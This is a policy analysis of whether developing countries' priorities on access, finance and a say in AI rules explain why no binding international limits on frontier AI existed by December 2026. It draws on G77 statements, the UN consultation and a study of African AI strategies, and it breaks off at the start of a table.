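# Developing countries' priorities and the absence of binding international limits on frontier AI

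## What was proposed, and who is meant by the Global South

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, nearly all in the United States and China. By December 2026, no binding international agreement prohibited anyone from building or releasing a model because of what it could do. Scientists, Nobel laureates and former heads of government had asked for international limits by the end of that year.

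One explanation for the absence of binding international limits on frontier AI is that many developing countries put access to AI, finance and a say in the rules first, and saw limits aimed at preventing catastrophe as a Northern agenda that would lock in the technological gap. Whether this is right depends on which countries and which limits are meant, and the meaning of both terms varies.

### The Global South and the Group of 77

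The Global South is a collective name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific. The label is political, so it includes India, which lies wholly north of the equator, and excludes Australia and New Zealand, which lie south of it. The *Classifications* of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, group countries by region, with no income test. The developing group broadly comprises Africa; Latin America and the Caribbean; Asia except Israel, Japan and South Korea; and Oceania except Australia and New Zealand. The UN's statisticians keep this division on the understanding that each state chooses its own group, which helps explain why Singapore counts as a developing country.

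At the UN these states negotiate largely through the Group of 77 (G77), which 77 of them founded in Geneva on 15 June 1964. The group says that it now has 134 members and that its chair, who acts as spokesman, rotates every year among Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean. Uruguay was chair in New York in 2026. The group issues statements as "the Group of 77 and China" because China works with it but does not consider itself a member. The group's membership is not the same as the Global South. Mexico, for example, helped found the group but left after it joined the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, in 1994.

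The G77 says it exists to promote its members' "collective economic interests". It will therefore raise finance and technology transfer whatever the subject, and its spokesman can put forward only positions that all 134 member governments can accept. Both facts affect how much readers can infer from a G77 statement on AI.

The countries of the Global South have little in common on AI. India is the most populous country in the world, has a large software industry and hosted an international AI summit in February 2026. The United Arab Emirates has oil wealth to invest in compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, and state-backed institutions there train their own models. Kenya has a lively technology sector and a mobile-money system that most adults use, but no company near the frontier. Chad is one of the least developed countries, a UN category for the poorest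 and most vulnerable states. Most of its households have no electricity, and it would have to improve its power supply before investing in compute.

These countries form smaller groups when their interests diverge. For the climate talks, the UNFCCC (the UN climate convention) lists India in a negotiating group with Brazil, South Africa and China, and the Emirates in the Arab States group with Sudan and Somalia, both least developed countries. No comparable set of smaller groups has formed around AI, so the joint statements obscure differences that the climate groups make visible. A claim about what the Global South wants is safe only when a joint statement, or a long series of national ones, supports it.

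### Red lines, capability limits and use prohibitions

A red line is a behaviour or use of AI that states would agree never to allow. Scientists had used the term for some years before it reached the UN. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes a 2023 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers. The statement recommended red lines, with any system that crossed one to be shut down immediately, along with all its copies. Developers would have to convince regulators, during training and again before deployment, that their most advanced models would not cross these lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* also put the burden of proof on developers, who could meet it with rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical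 proofs.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), the campaign that took the idea to the UN, uses "red lines" for two kinds of rule, and developing states have treated them differently.

A capability limit is a rule against building or releasing AI that can do certain things or passes a set threshold. The campaign's organisers give two examples: a ban on developing systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, and a ban on deploying systems that help people to develop weapons of mass destruction. Such a rule applies before anyone has misused a model, so someone has to test what the model can do, and the builder has to hold it back if it exceeds the limit.

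A use prohibition bans a particular application of AI, however powerful the model. A ban on social scoring, in which an authority rates people by their conduct and treats them accordingly, applies equally to a crude statistical model and a frontier one. A ban on giving an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons also applies to both. The same model remains lawful for other purposes.

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its member states to develop biological weapons, with or without AI, but it does not limit the biological knowledge of the AI models that companies may release.

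Some proposals do not fit a single category. The organisers list "large-scale superhuman persuasion" among uses, but their version combines a threshold with an application, since it would prohibit deploying systems that are more persuasive than human experts and are used to manipulate large populations. Pacing, the deliberate slowing of frontier development, differs from both because it limits speed and need not set a point that developers may never pass.

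The distinction between capability limits and use prohibitions also determines who would have to change their behaviour. A capability limit would today restrain a small number of companies in a few countries. It would not affect what a firm in Nairobi does now, though it might stop something the firm hopes to do in ten years. A use prohibition applies to police forces, ministries and armies in every country that accepts it, as soon as it takes effect. Capability limits would therefore seem to burden poorer states less, so it is a little surprising that, according to the explanation under test, these states object to capability limits in particular.

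### Treaties and resolutions

A binding agreement is a treaty or other instrument that creates legal obligations for the states that join it. States usually join by signing and then ratifying, and a state that does neither has no obligations under the treaty. If a capability limit bound every country except the United States and China, most of the world's frontier developers could still legally exceed it in their home countries.

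Governments have mostly produced non-binding declarations, principles and recommendations on AI. UN General Assembly resolutions are also generally non-binding. The UN Charter empowers the Assembly to discuss and recommend, and its binding decisions mostly concern the UN's own affairs, such as the budget. Even if all 193 members voted for a resolution against self-replicating AI, the vote alone would not legally oblige them to comply. A resolution can still matter a good deal, because it can open treaty negotiations or record a norm that states later treat as law.

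Campaigners sometimes don't distinguish between binding and non-binding agreements. As evidence that states have agreed on such limits before, the organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, a binding treaty with an inspection body that has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles. They also cite the UN General Assembly's 2005 declaration on human cloning, which is not binding. UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a non-binding recommendation in 2021 that calls for prohibiting social scoring and mass surveillance with AI.

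The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature on 5 September 2024, is a binding treaty that requires its parties to keep AI systems compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The campaign's organisers point out that it is essentially technology-neutral. It sets no limits on model capabilities.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The campaign began on 22 September 2025, around the opening of the General Assembly's 80th session. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, both civil-society groups, run it. According to *Civil society*, a page on the OECD's AI policy site, over 200 people and more than 50 organisations had signed at the launch; by the summer of 2026 the organisers counted more than 300 people and 90 organisations.

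The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and senior staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Chinese signatories were prominent, among them the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the AI company Z.ai. Signatories from the rest of the developing world were less prominent: two former presidents, Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia and Francisco Sagasti of Peru, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, and organisations from Bangladesh, Nepal, India and the Gambia. Their support is some evidence against the idea that red lines appeal only to the North, though former presidents cannot commit their governments. No state signed, because the organisers invited only individuals and organisations.

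The signatories urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them operational, with robust enforcement. They did not specify the red lines, which the organisers left to talks between scientists and diplomats, offering their own examples only as illustrations. The organisers envisaged enforcement through a treaty, national regulators with the power to license advanced systems and punish violations, and an international verification body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

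The end-of-2026 deadline did not require a treaty. The OECD page describes the goal as an "international political agreement", which need not be a legal one. By that date, the organisers planned for either a General Assembly resolution welcoming red lines and inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement by willing states to launch talks on a treaty. Few treaties go from first call to signature in as little as fifteen months, so the lack of one in December 2026 is not very informative. It is more useful to ask why negotiations had not started.

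### What existed by December 2026

According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a statement on controlling frontier models on 21 September 2026, endorsed by 22 political leaders. The endorsers included leaders from South Africa, Kenya and the Emirates, but none from the United States, China, Britain or France. The leaders wanted mandatory testing before deployment, and asked UN members to explore an institution that could bring governments together when systems crossed defined capability thresholds. They did not define those thresholds, and the statement is not binding.

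Later that month, American AI executives signed an accord at the White House to police themselves. The accord is "morally binding", according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026). France promoted a Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government had signed by late November. Talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva closed on 21 November with an agreement to continue them for two more years.

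Two days later the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* quotes his call there in more modest terms, asking states to "begin discussions" on one. In both accounts, the framework did not yet exist. On 24 November he told the Security Council that states should use two new UN bodies, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, to build cooperation. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that this meant agreeing on common baselines for frontier systems, which suggests that states had not yet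 done so.

### Three claims, and the evidence each would need

The explanation that blames developing countries' priorities contains three claims, and each could hold without the others.

One claim is that many developing states put access first. Access here covers capacity-building, benefit-sharing and a seat in the forums where other countries write the rules. Capacity-building is help with the skills, institutions, infrastructure and finance a country needs to use, develop and govern AI. Benefit-sharing gives countries without frontier AI access to the technology, income from it or the resources to build it. Because a priority is a ranking, it isn't enough to show that states mentioned these demands. The evidence has to show what governments asked for first, what they insisted on keeping when a text was shortened, or what they offered to give up in exchange. It also has to come from enough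 governments to justify the word "many".

Even a clear ranking of priorities would not show what these governments thought of limits, since a government can want both AI's benefits and limits on AI. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, in the extracts that Wasil and Durgin collected, called for every country to share in AI's benefits and for testing according to levels of risk. At Bridgetown, the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. She also reported that participants wanted support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

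Another claim is that developing states thought limits on frontier AI capabilities would serve the leading powers by keeping latecomers behind. Scholars and commentators can make this entrenchment argument even if no government holds it, so evidence for the claim must come from officials' statements about capability limits. A minister who attacks export controls on chips, or complains that rich countries dominate a summit, is objecting to unequal power, which does not show what he thinks of a ban on self-replicating systems.

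The last claim, that these priorities and suspicions weakened support for binding limits, is causal and by far the hardest to establish. The best evidence would be a negotiation in which someone proposed a capability limit and developing states had it removed, voted it down or traded it for something they wanted more. The next best would be signs that sponsors never proposed a limit because they expected such resistance. In either case, one would also have to ask whether countries with frontier companies, such as the United States and China, would have refused limits regardless. If so, the preferences of Kenya or Chad may be real but would not explain the absence of limits.

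Judging developing countries' positions requires distinguishing opposition from silence. A state opposes a red line when it votes against it, objects to it on the record or asks for its removal from a draft. A state that has taken no position is silent, and the reasons may be mundane. It may not have been asked. The red-lines organisers reported engaging diplomats from over twenty countries; even if all of those countries belonged to the G77, about a hundred members would not have been involved. A small mission in New York or Geneva may have no official to spare for AI. The G77 itself may leave a subject out because its members disagree or because the subject falls outside the group's economic remit.

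Refusing to sign is stronger evidence than silence, though still ambiguous. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in Spain signed a non-binding pledge on military AI. Delegates quoted in Asia Financial's *China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use* attributed some of the hesitation to strained relations between the United States and its European allies, while an adviser to the process said that some governments were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies. The other fifty countries therefore cannot all be counted as opponents of the pledge's content, and nobody outside the delegations could say how many were.

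## Why access to AI came first for many developing states

In July 2026 governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue, the UN's annual meeting on AI governance. Five days earlier they had received a preliminary report from the UN's Scientific Panel, 40 specialists who serve in a personal capacity. The Panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, had both signed the call for red lines. The report covered catastrophic risks as well as the AI divide, but its figures on the divide help explain why a government might ask for access first.

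### How AI is distributed across countries

In 2025 the United States held 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters and China held 15%, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). All other countries shared the remaining 10%. That remainder includes Western Europe, Japan and the Gulf states, so developing countries other than China had less than 10% of the total, and probably much less.

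Although these figures count computing hardware by location, a start-up in Nairobi can rent computing power from a data centre abroad. But the foreign supplier can withdraw that access, which the Panel's members regard as a source of coercive power over countries without enough compute of their own.

Models follow the same pattern. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13, or about 12%. Private firms built 91% of all these models, so even in the producing countries, companies make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release.

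The supply chain behind the chips is narrower still. ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC manufactures the most advanced chips, and NVIDIA designs chips for AI. The United Nations panel lists these among the steps in which one provider has at least 80% of the world market. A government that wants its own modern AI data centre will probably depend on all three companies.

This division only partly follows the line between North and South. China has more of this computing power than all other countries except the United States combined, and the panel found that many advanced economies lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Still, a rich country without a frontier company can usually pay for access and has regulators who can learn that expertise, while poorer countries often lack both the money and the regulators.

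Developers train their models mostly on text from a few languages. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers build and test AI for only a small fraction of them. The panel cites an estimate that developers could already include more than 1,000 languages in a meaningful way, because the necessary data and the social and digital conditions exist, so public investment could make a difference. The shortage of text also affects safety, because models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. The panel gives the example of a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and a local language, which safeguards designed elsewhere may not cover.

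Skilled people are harder to count. The panel names engineering talent, along with computing power and data, as an input held by a handful of firms and countries, but gives no national totals for talent. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026), a study of African AI policy, offers an indirect measure. It cites an estimate that Africa, with nearly a fifth of the world's people, accounts for less than 0.5% of the world's production of machine learning and large language models. Weak infrastructure also reduces the supply of talent, because researchers without machines to work on tend to leave.

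Many people lack the internet access or electricity they would need to use AI. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who heads the UN's telecommunication agency, said 2.2 billion people are still offline, in remarks that IT-Online, a South African technology news site, published at the start of the Dialogue. More than half a billion people in sub-Saharan Africa live without electricity. The Nigerian investor Tony Elumelu said in 2025 that, without ordinary electricity, Africa "should not even talk about AI". Most African governments that have published a view seem to disagree with him. They hope to "leapfrog" a stage of development, as their citizens did when they bought mobile phones without ever having had a landline.

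Finally, many developing countries lack influence over AI rules. By UNCTAD's count, 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance, and fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. More invitations would help a country that already has a position, but a country without a strategy may also need officials who can write one, so having a say in the rules also depends on capacity-building.

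### What governments expected AI to bring

Expectations for AI are high. Nigeria's government links AI to its aim of building a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda's wants the country to be an AI hub for Africa. Annalena Baerbock, then President of the UN General Assembly, said that well-governed AI could speed up progress on nearly all of the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets that all UN members adopted for 2030.

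The United Nations panel was more careful about how such gains come about. It distinguished between access to an AI system and adoption, which means building the system into how a clinic, firm or ministry works. Access alone generates no economic value. Adoption needs skills, good data, changed procedures and some capacity to experiment, and it can fail because costs are high or nobody can identify a worthwhile use. Even after successful adoption, the technology spreads unevenly between firms, sectors and countries, and it affects national productivity and jobs only once it has spread.

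In India, for example, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, and has saved thousands of patients' sight. This was possible because a care network already existed to give those patients follow-up treatment. In a district without eye doctors, the same software would diagnose the disease but do little to help patients keep their sight.

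The evidence on jobs also suggests that institutions matter a great deal. In the United States, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to other workers, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. If two rich countries differ by that much, neither result reliably predicts what will happen in Zambia. Researchers have mostly studied advanced economies, large firms and formal work, but most workers in low-income countries have informal jobs. Forecasts of AI-driven growth in these countries therefore rest on assumptions that few people have tested there.

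The direction of the effect is also uncertain. AI may narrow the gap between weaker and stronger workers on a given task and still widen the gap between countries. If income shifts from workers to owners of capital abroad, a government that depends on taxing wages could lose revenue. The panel's report therefore gives governments reasons both to want AI and to worry about it.

These conditions help explain why developing states ask for much more than cheap chatbot subscriptions. Lower prices alone would not meet most of the demand, because states also need power supply, trained civil servants, local-language data and hospitals that can act on a diagnosis. These take years and money to build, which is why requests for capacity-building so often come with requests for finance.

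### How governments answered the UN's consultation

Before the Global Dialogue, the UN asked governments, companies, researchers, civil-society groups and individuals for written submissions. It had received 1,532 by the deadline of 30 April 2026, according to its *FAQ* on the meeting. IT-Online reported on the opening day that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

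This is the most direct evidence of a ranking, and it is weaker than it sounds. The form, as the response from the OECD (2026) reproduces it, offered seven themes and asked each respondent to select at most four. The themes were:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI;
- capacity-building;
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI;
- interoperability, meaning rules that work together across borders;
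- human rights;
- transparency, accountability and human oversight;
- open-source software, open data and open models.

"First" most likely means that more governments chose capacity-building than any other theme, since the question did not ask them to rank the four choices. A government that chose both capacity-building and safety would have counted toward both totals, so the reported result is compatible with a large majority of governments wanting both.

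The wording matters as well. Respondents were to name priorities "for urgent action and active engagement by your entity", which is a question about what the respondent itself means to work on. Officials in Lusaka might reasonably tick capacity-building because they can run a training programme, and leave frontier safety to countries that have frontier companies, without thinking safety less important for the world. (Safety did stand at the top of the list, where a hurried respondent would see it first. That makes the governments' preference for the second item a little more telling.)

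It is also unclear which governments these were. The United Nations page on the Dialogue records submissions from every regional group but gives no regional totals, and neither that page nor the news report separates rich governments from poor ones. It is a fair guess that developing countries produced the result, since they make up most of the UN's membership, but the total would not distinguish their replies from a handful sent by European ministries with aid budgets.

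Aneja and Gupta (2026), writing for the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other kind of respondent. They do not break down civil society submissions by region, so their figures do not show what African civil society chose. Even so, if most non-government groups put safety first in a consultation where Asia and Africa supplied most of the replies, it is hard to treat safety as a concern of the North alone, and the sharper division may be between governments and all other respondents.

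Individual submissions show that the two concerns easily go together. A submission from CCG and GNI (2026), a research centre in Delhi and an international network on digital rights, asked for dedicated funding for capacity-building and for concrete commitments from states and companies, with mechanisms to hold them to account. The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) justified choosing safety by citing rapidly growing evidence of AI harms. The heading "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" is also broad enough that groups worried about biased welfare software and groups worried about self-replicating models would both choose it, so the vote for safety is not a vote for capability limits either.

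### What African governments wrote and said

Iluobe and Selvan studied documents in which governments could explain their positions more fully. They collected AI strategies or policy frameworks from thirteen African countries and the African Union, the organisation of the continent's 55 states, as they stood in mid-2026. They added 35 speeches, press releases and public statements that ten countries and the African Union issued from 2023 to 2026.

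They read every document in full and rated it by hand. For the strategies, they recorded the general tone, the emphasis on development, the prominence of safety and risk, and the depth of the framework (whether it named institutions, monitoring and enforcement). They considered classifying the texts with software but judged the collection too small and varied.

All fourteen strategies received a "high" rating for development. Safety ratings vary widely, and the ratings for a country's strategy and its leaders' public statements sometimes differ.

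| Government | Safety in the strategy | Safety in speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High |
| Nigeria | High | Medium |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| African Union | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium |
| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low |
| Zambia | Low | Low |
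| Benin | Low | Not in the sample |
| Egypt | Low | Not in the sample |
| Mauritania | Low | Not in the sample |
| Senegal | Low | Not in the sample |
| Uganda | Not in the sample | Low |

Six of the thirteen national strategies score low on safety, and only Morocco's and Nigeria's score high. Nine countries have ratings for both their strategies and their speeches. Four of them (Nigeria, Ghana, Rwanda and Ethiopia) rate lower on safety in their speeches than in their strategies, and only South Africa rates higher. Ethiopia has the widest gap. The study's epigraph, "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI", comes from Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed.

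Ministers' speeches may be a better guide to priorities than strategy documents. A strategy can include a chapter on ethics and risk without taking anything away from the chapter on growth, while a minister with ten minutes to speak has to choose. But ministers also choose with an audience in mind, and one addressing investors will talk about opportunity whatever the cabinet thinks.

Morocco is the only case in either set where the study rates development below "high". In Morocco's public statements, it rates safety high and development medium. So the government of an African country that is fairly poor by world standards can still be cautious about advanced AI.

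Where the documents address safety, they focus on what Iluobe and Selvan call proximate risks: disinformation, privacy, biased algorithms, cybercrime and lost jobs. They give little attention to what the two call structural risks, such as concentrated power, weakened human oversight and advanced systems with goals at odds with human welfare. Iluobe and Selvan include Kenya's strategy in this pattern, which seems harsh, because Kenya's government lists data colonialism (foreign firms' extraction of a country's data) and the power of platforms among its concerns, and both look much like concentrated power. The finding that the documents neglect structural risks is better supported for loss of control over AI than for structural risks in general.

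The ratings have several limits. The study does not report whether a second, independent reader would have agreed with them. It leaves out some public material because of language and translation problems. Most African states have no AI strategy, so the sample consists of the governments that have engaged most with the subject. Iluobe and Selvan suspect that safety gets lower priority elsewhere on the continent, although a state without a strategy has not really ranked development above safety either. They also write as advocates who want African governments to take structural risks more seriously.

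The larger problem is that the development rating never varies, so it explains very little. Governments write AI strategies largely to say what they want from AI, and an American or Japanese strategy might well score "high" on development too. Iluobe and Selvan accept that Africa is not unique in putting adoption ahead of governance. Their comparison of safety ratings is more informative, because African governments are spread from low to high.

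### The G77 statement in Geneva

The broadest statement of priorities came at the Dialogue, where Uruguay's delegation spoke for the 134 governments of the Group of 77 and China (2026). The delegation said that, for the group, AI is "first and foremost, a development issue". Diplomatic texts rarely rank priorities this explicitly.

The delegation proposed four areas of work. It wanted capacity-building to go beyond isolated training courses and become a permanent part of international cooperation, with support for universities, regulators and research centres, technology transfer, and fair access to data and digital infrastructure. It wanted to put "innovative voluntary financing options" into practice so that developing countries could pay for machines, people and institutions. It also asked for future Dialogues to connect policy discussion with practical partnerships, and for better coordination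 between the UN bodies working on AI.

These requests are fairly modest. Finance from rich countries would be voluntary, half of the list concerns how the UN organises its work, and nothing on it would require a frontier company to share a model. The delegation set a more ambitious standard for the Dialogue, which it would judge by whether more developing countries gained access to knowledge, infrastructure, financing, technology and partnerships. Its measures of success did not include reducing the danger from advanced AI.

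The statement covers safety in one short paragraph near the end. The group recognised the importance of "safe, secure, trustworthy" AI and said that transparency, accountability, human oversight, safeguards against bias and respect for international law were essential. But it added that "these principles must be accompanied by concrete support" so that every country could put them into practice. This condition makes sense for duties that fall on every government and cost money, such as checking public-sector algorithms for bias. The need for support is less obvious for a limit on what a few companies may build.

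Speaking for the group, Uruguay's delegation welcomed the United Nations Scientific Panel's evidence that computing power, models and expertise are concentrated in few hands, and said it confirmed what developing countries had long been saying. The delegation did not mention the panel's warnings that the gap between AI's capabilities and the means of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems do not yet exist. The word "risks" appears once in the statement, as a verb, in a sentence about AI reinforcing inequality.

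That omission is good evidence of the group's priorities, but it does little to show that the group opposes binding limits. The delegation never mentioned frontier models, thresholds, red lines or prohibitions, so it never objected to them. It did ask for respect for national sovereignty and "policy space", a standard G77 phrase for a government's freedom to choose its own economic policies. A negotiator could later use that phrase to argue against an international limit on AI, but in Geneva the delegation used it when making the general point that member states should remain at the centre of the UN process.

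The G77's economic remit also makes it less surprising that the statement put development ahead of security. The individual African strategies therefore matter, because they show that governments also put development first when they did not have to agree a text with 133 others.

### Why safety ranked lower

One possible reason is that safety resembles a luxury good, which governments buy only after meeting more basic needs. Iluobe and Selvan see some merit in this explanation but think it incomplete, since many of the harms have already arrived. During Kenya's 2022 elections, altered audio clips and automated social-media accounts helped inflame ethnic tensions. OpenAI documented attempts to use generative AI to influence Ghana's presidential election. Ministers whose own voices could be faked have reason to see protection from such harms as a basic need.

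They also offer a more practical explanation, which fits their ratings better. Disinformation and misuse of personal data have identifiable victims and are already covered by existing regulators, whereas loss of control over an advanced system has no local victim and no ministry obviously responsible for it. Even officials who take the danger seriously may not know what their country could do about it. If so, the documents contain little about frontier risks because governments see no way to act on them. That would make silence about international limits likely, but it gives no reason to expect resistance.

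Some researchers in the Global South reject putting access first. Aneja and Gupta criticise the UN's digital policy work for assuming throughout that more access to AI is always desirable and that the lack of it is a deficit to fill. They note that the Dialogue's organisers listed opportunities and capacity ahead of safety and human rights, and they ask who profits when what they call a "brittle and risky technology" spreads. They want the UN to work towards mandatory disclosures and enforceable red lines for AI companies and governments. Their article does not commit any government, but it shows that the South's complaint about unequal power can also lead to a case for stricter rules.

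A government could agree with the G77's order of priorities and still support a capability limit, since the ranking mostly concerns how to use scarce money and officials. The order would matter if access to AI conflicted with a limit, for instance if a limit delayed the models that Benin hoped to use, or if richer states offered finance only in return for signing one. The UN's consultation form had no question about what governments would choose in that case.

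## The argument that limits on frontier AI would preserve the leaders' advantage

According to the entrenchment argument, a limit on frontier AI would keep latecomers behind today's leaders, whatever its sponsors intended. The argument gives governments that put access first a reason to fear that such a limit would deny them that access.

The argument became more widely known in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called on leading developers to slow down and the heads of several rivals agreed. Many of the statements below date from those weeks, so they are mostly about the pace of AI development and apply only partly to a treaty that bans particular capabilities.

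### The four premises

The argument starts from a premise few people dispute, that the leaders already have what a limit would deny to others. The United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power, and investment is even more lopsided. *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China (Cai and Guan 2026). Africa has about 260 data centres, less than 6% of the American total.

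Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe how the companies with the best models attract more researchers and funding, which help them stay ahead. If so, the gap will persist or grow even without limits, so a critic of limits still has to show that a rule would make it worse.

Proponents of this argument usually point to compliance costs. Limits bring licences, tests and inspections, and a safety audit may need much the same specialists whether the developer has ten thousand customers or a hundred million, so the smaller firm pays more per customer. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) collected complaints of this kind. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, said that a slowdown arranged privately among the leaders would favour the few labs with the most compute, capital and distribution. Alvaro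 Bedoya, a former member of the US Federal Trade Commission, warned that firms locked out of competition would have to sell themselves to a leader or close. Neither gave a figure for the cost.

How much a latecomer pays also depends on which developers the rule covers. A five-person firm in Nairobi would need a licence if the rule covered every developer. If it covered only developers of models above a high threshold, the firm would pay nothing until it approached that threshold, and by then it would presumably have investors to help with the cost.

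The argument also assumes that powerful countries will write exceptions for themselves, as critics say the nuclear powers once did. Some proposals for controlling frontier AI give grounds for this suspicion. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that manufacturers could sell the most advanced chips preferentially, and perhaps one day exclusively, to a partnership of companies and governments led by the United States. It acknowledges that this might reduce the number of frontier projects from about four to one.

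*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a more even-handed limit, a halt that would apply to all countries, including the United States and China. But it says that any deal must accommodate the strategic interests of those two powers, while other developers would either join or have their work suppressed. An Indonesian official might accept the halt but still question who would have the power to suppress other developers' work.

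Amodei's proposal supports this premise better than either document does. Besides calling for a slower pace, he asked the United States to tighten controls on chip exports to China and to act against Chinese labs that he said were using distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. These two measures are aimed at followers, whereas a general slowdown would also hold back the leaders.

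The last premise is that countries left behind become dependent on the countries ahead. Okolo and Raji argue that countries without their own models have to adopt systems designed for other places, while foreign companies dominate their markets at the expense of local ones. Open-weight models partly reduce this dependence because their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can download, run and adapt them. Xinhua's *China's AI models bring innovation, opportunities, not threats* (2026) presents Chinese open-weight models as a way for developing countries to build their own services and keep control of their data. The piece is promotional, and a firm in Lahore that builds on a Chinese model will still depend on a Chinese company for the next version.

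The argument is right, however, that developing countries could lose from such limits. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model or supervise its use, so a rule against releasing dangerous capabilities would probably restrict open-weight models sooner than models that customers reach through a company's servers. This would first affect the countries that most need models they can download for free.

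### Who makes the argument

Chinese state media made the case most forcefully. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call* reports that a China Daily editorial compared the American companies' plan to a club that had written its rules before announcing the guest list. Chen's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI* reports that the Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Four days later, Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) concluded that the executives wanted market dominance, since their companies were still adding computing power and preparing new models. That may be their motive, but a self-interested company can still propose a rule that happens to help its rivals.

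China's government was milder than its newspapers. According to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman said that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would hamper sound governance. He called for open and inclusive development but did not reject limits. On the same day, China's standards body published an updated safety framework that warned that AI was tending towards "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps to build better AI. Amodei had cited the same trend as a reason for caution.

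China is a poor proxy for the Global South on this question, because a rule that froze countries' current rankings in frontier AI would leave China behind the United States and ahead of everyone else.

Two academics in Shanghai, Hao Shinan and Liu Jiaqi, made the argument on behalf of developing countries in a commentary for ECNS (2026), a Chinese state news site. They wrote that AI governance should start from development rather than restriction, and that safety must not become a pretext for cutting countries off from technology. They also quoted Thailand's prime minister, who told a conference in Shanghai that emerging economies must be "active contributors to the AI future, not merely consumers of technology developed elsewhere". That quotation is the only part of the commentary that comes from a developing country's government. It expresses an ambition that a badly designed limit could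 frustrate, but it contains no objection to limits.

Some civil-society groups in the South instead blame the lack of rules for the leaders' advantage. Sequera Buzarquis writes in *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective*, for the Paraguayan digital-rights group TEDIC, that existing frameworks are insufficient and non-binding, and that AI is spreading so fast that it deepens the imbalance between North and South. If she is right, the lack of binding limits helps the leaders more than limits would.

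President Trump made the opposite complaint, that a slowdown would please only China. The two complaints can both be reasonable, but they apply to different slowdowns. Chinese companies would gain ground if only American companies had to slow down, while the leaders would keep their advantage if every company had to stop where it is.

### An invented example

Suppose a single score measures the best AI model a country has built. The leader's model scores 100 and the follower's 60, and each country gains 10 points a year. (These numbers are invented.) Without a limit, the leader reaches 150 after five years and the follower reaches 110. The follower has nearly doubled its score but is still 40 points behind.

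Suppose an agreement caps everyone at 110. The leader reaches the cap within a year and has to stop, while the follower keeps advancing and catches up in the fifth year. The cap does not slow the follower during that time, because the follower would have taken just as long to reach 110 without it.

A licensing regime can undo this result. If the cap stays at 110 but going beyond 70 requires a licence, and only the leader gets one, then after five years the leader stands at 110 and the follower at 70. The follower might lack a licence because it cannot afford the tests or because the licensing body distrusts its government. The gap is 40, the same as with no rule, but the follower is 40 points lower than it would have been without one.

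The table adds three other rules to the same example.

| Rule | Leader after five years | Follower after five years | Gap |
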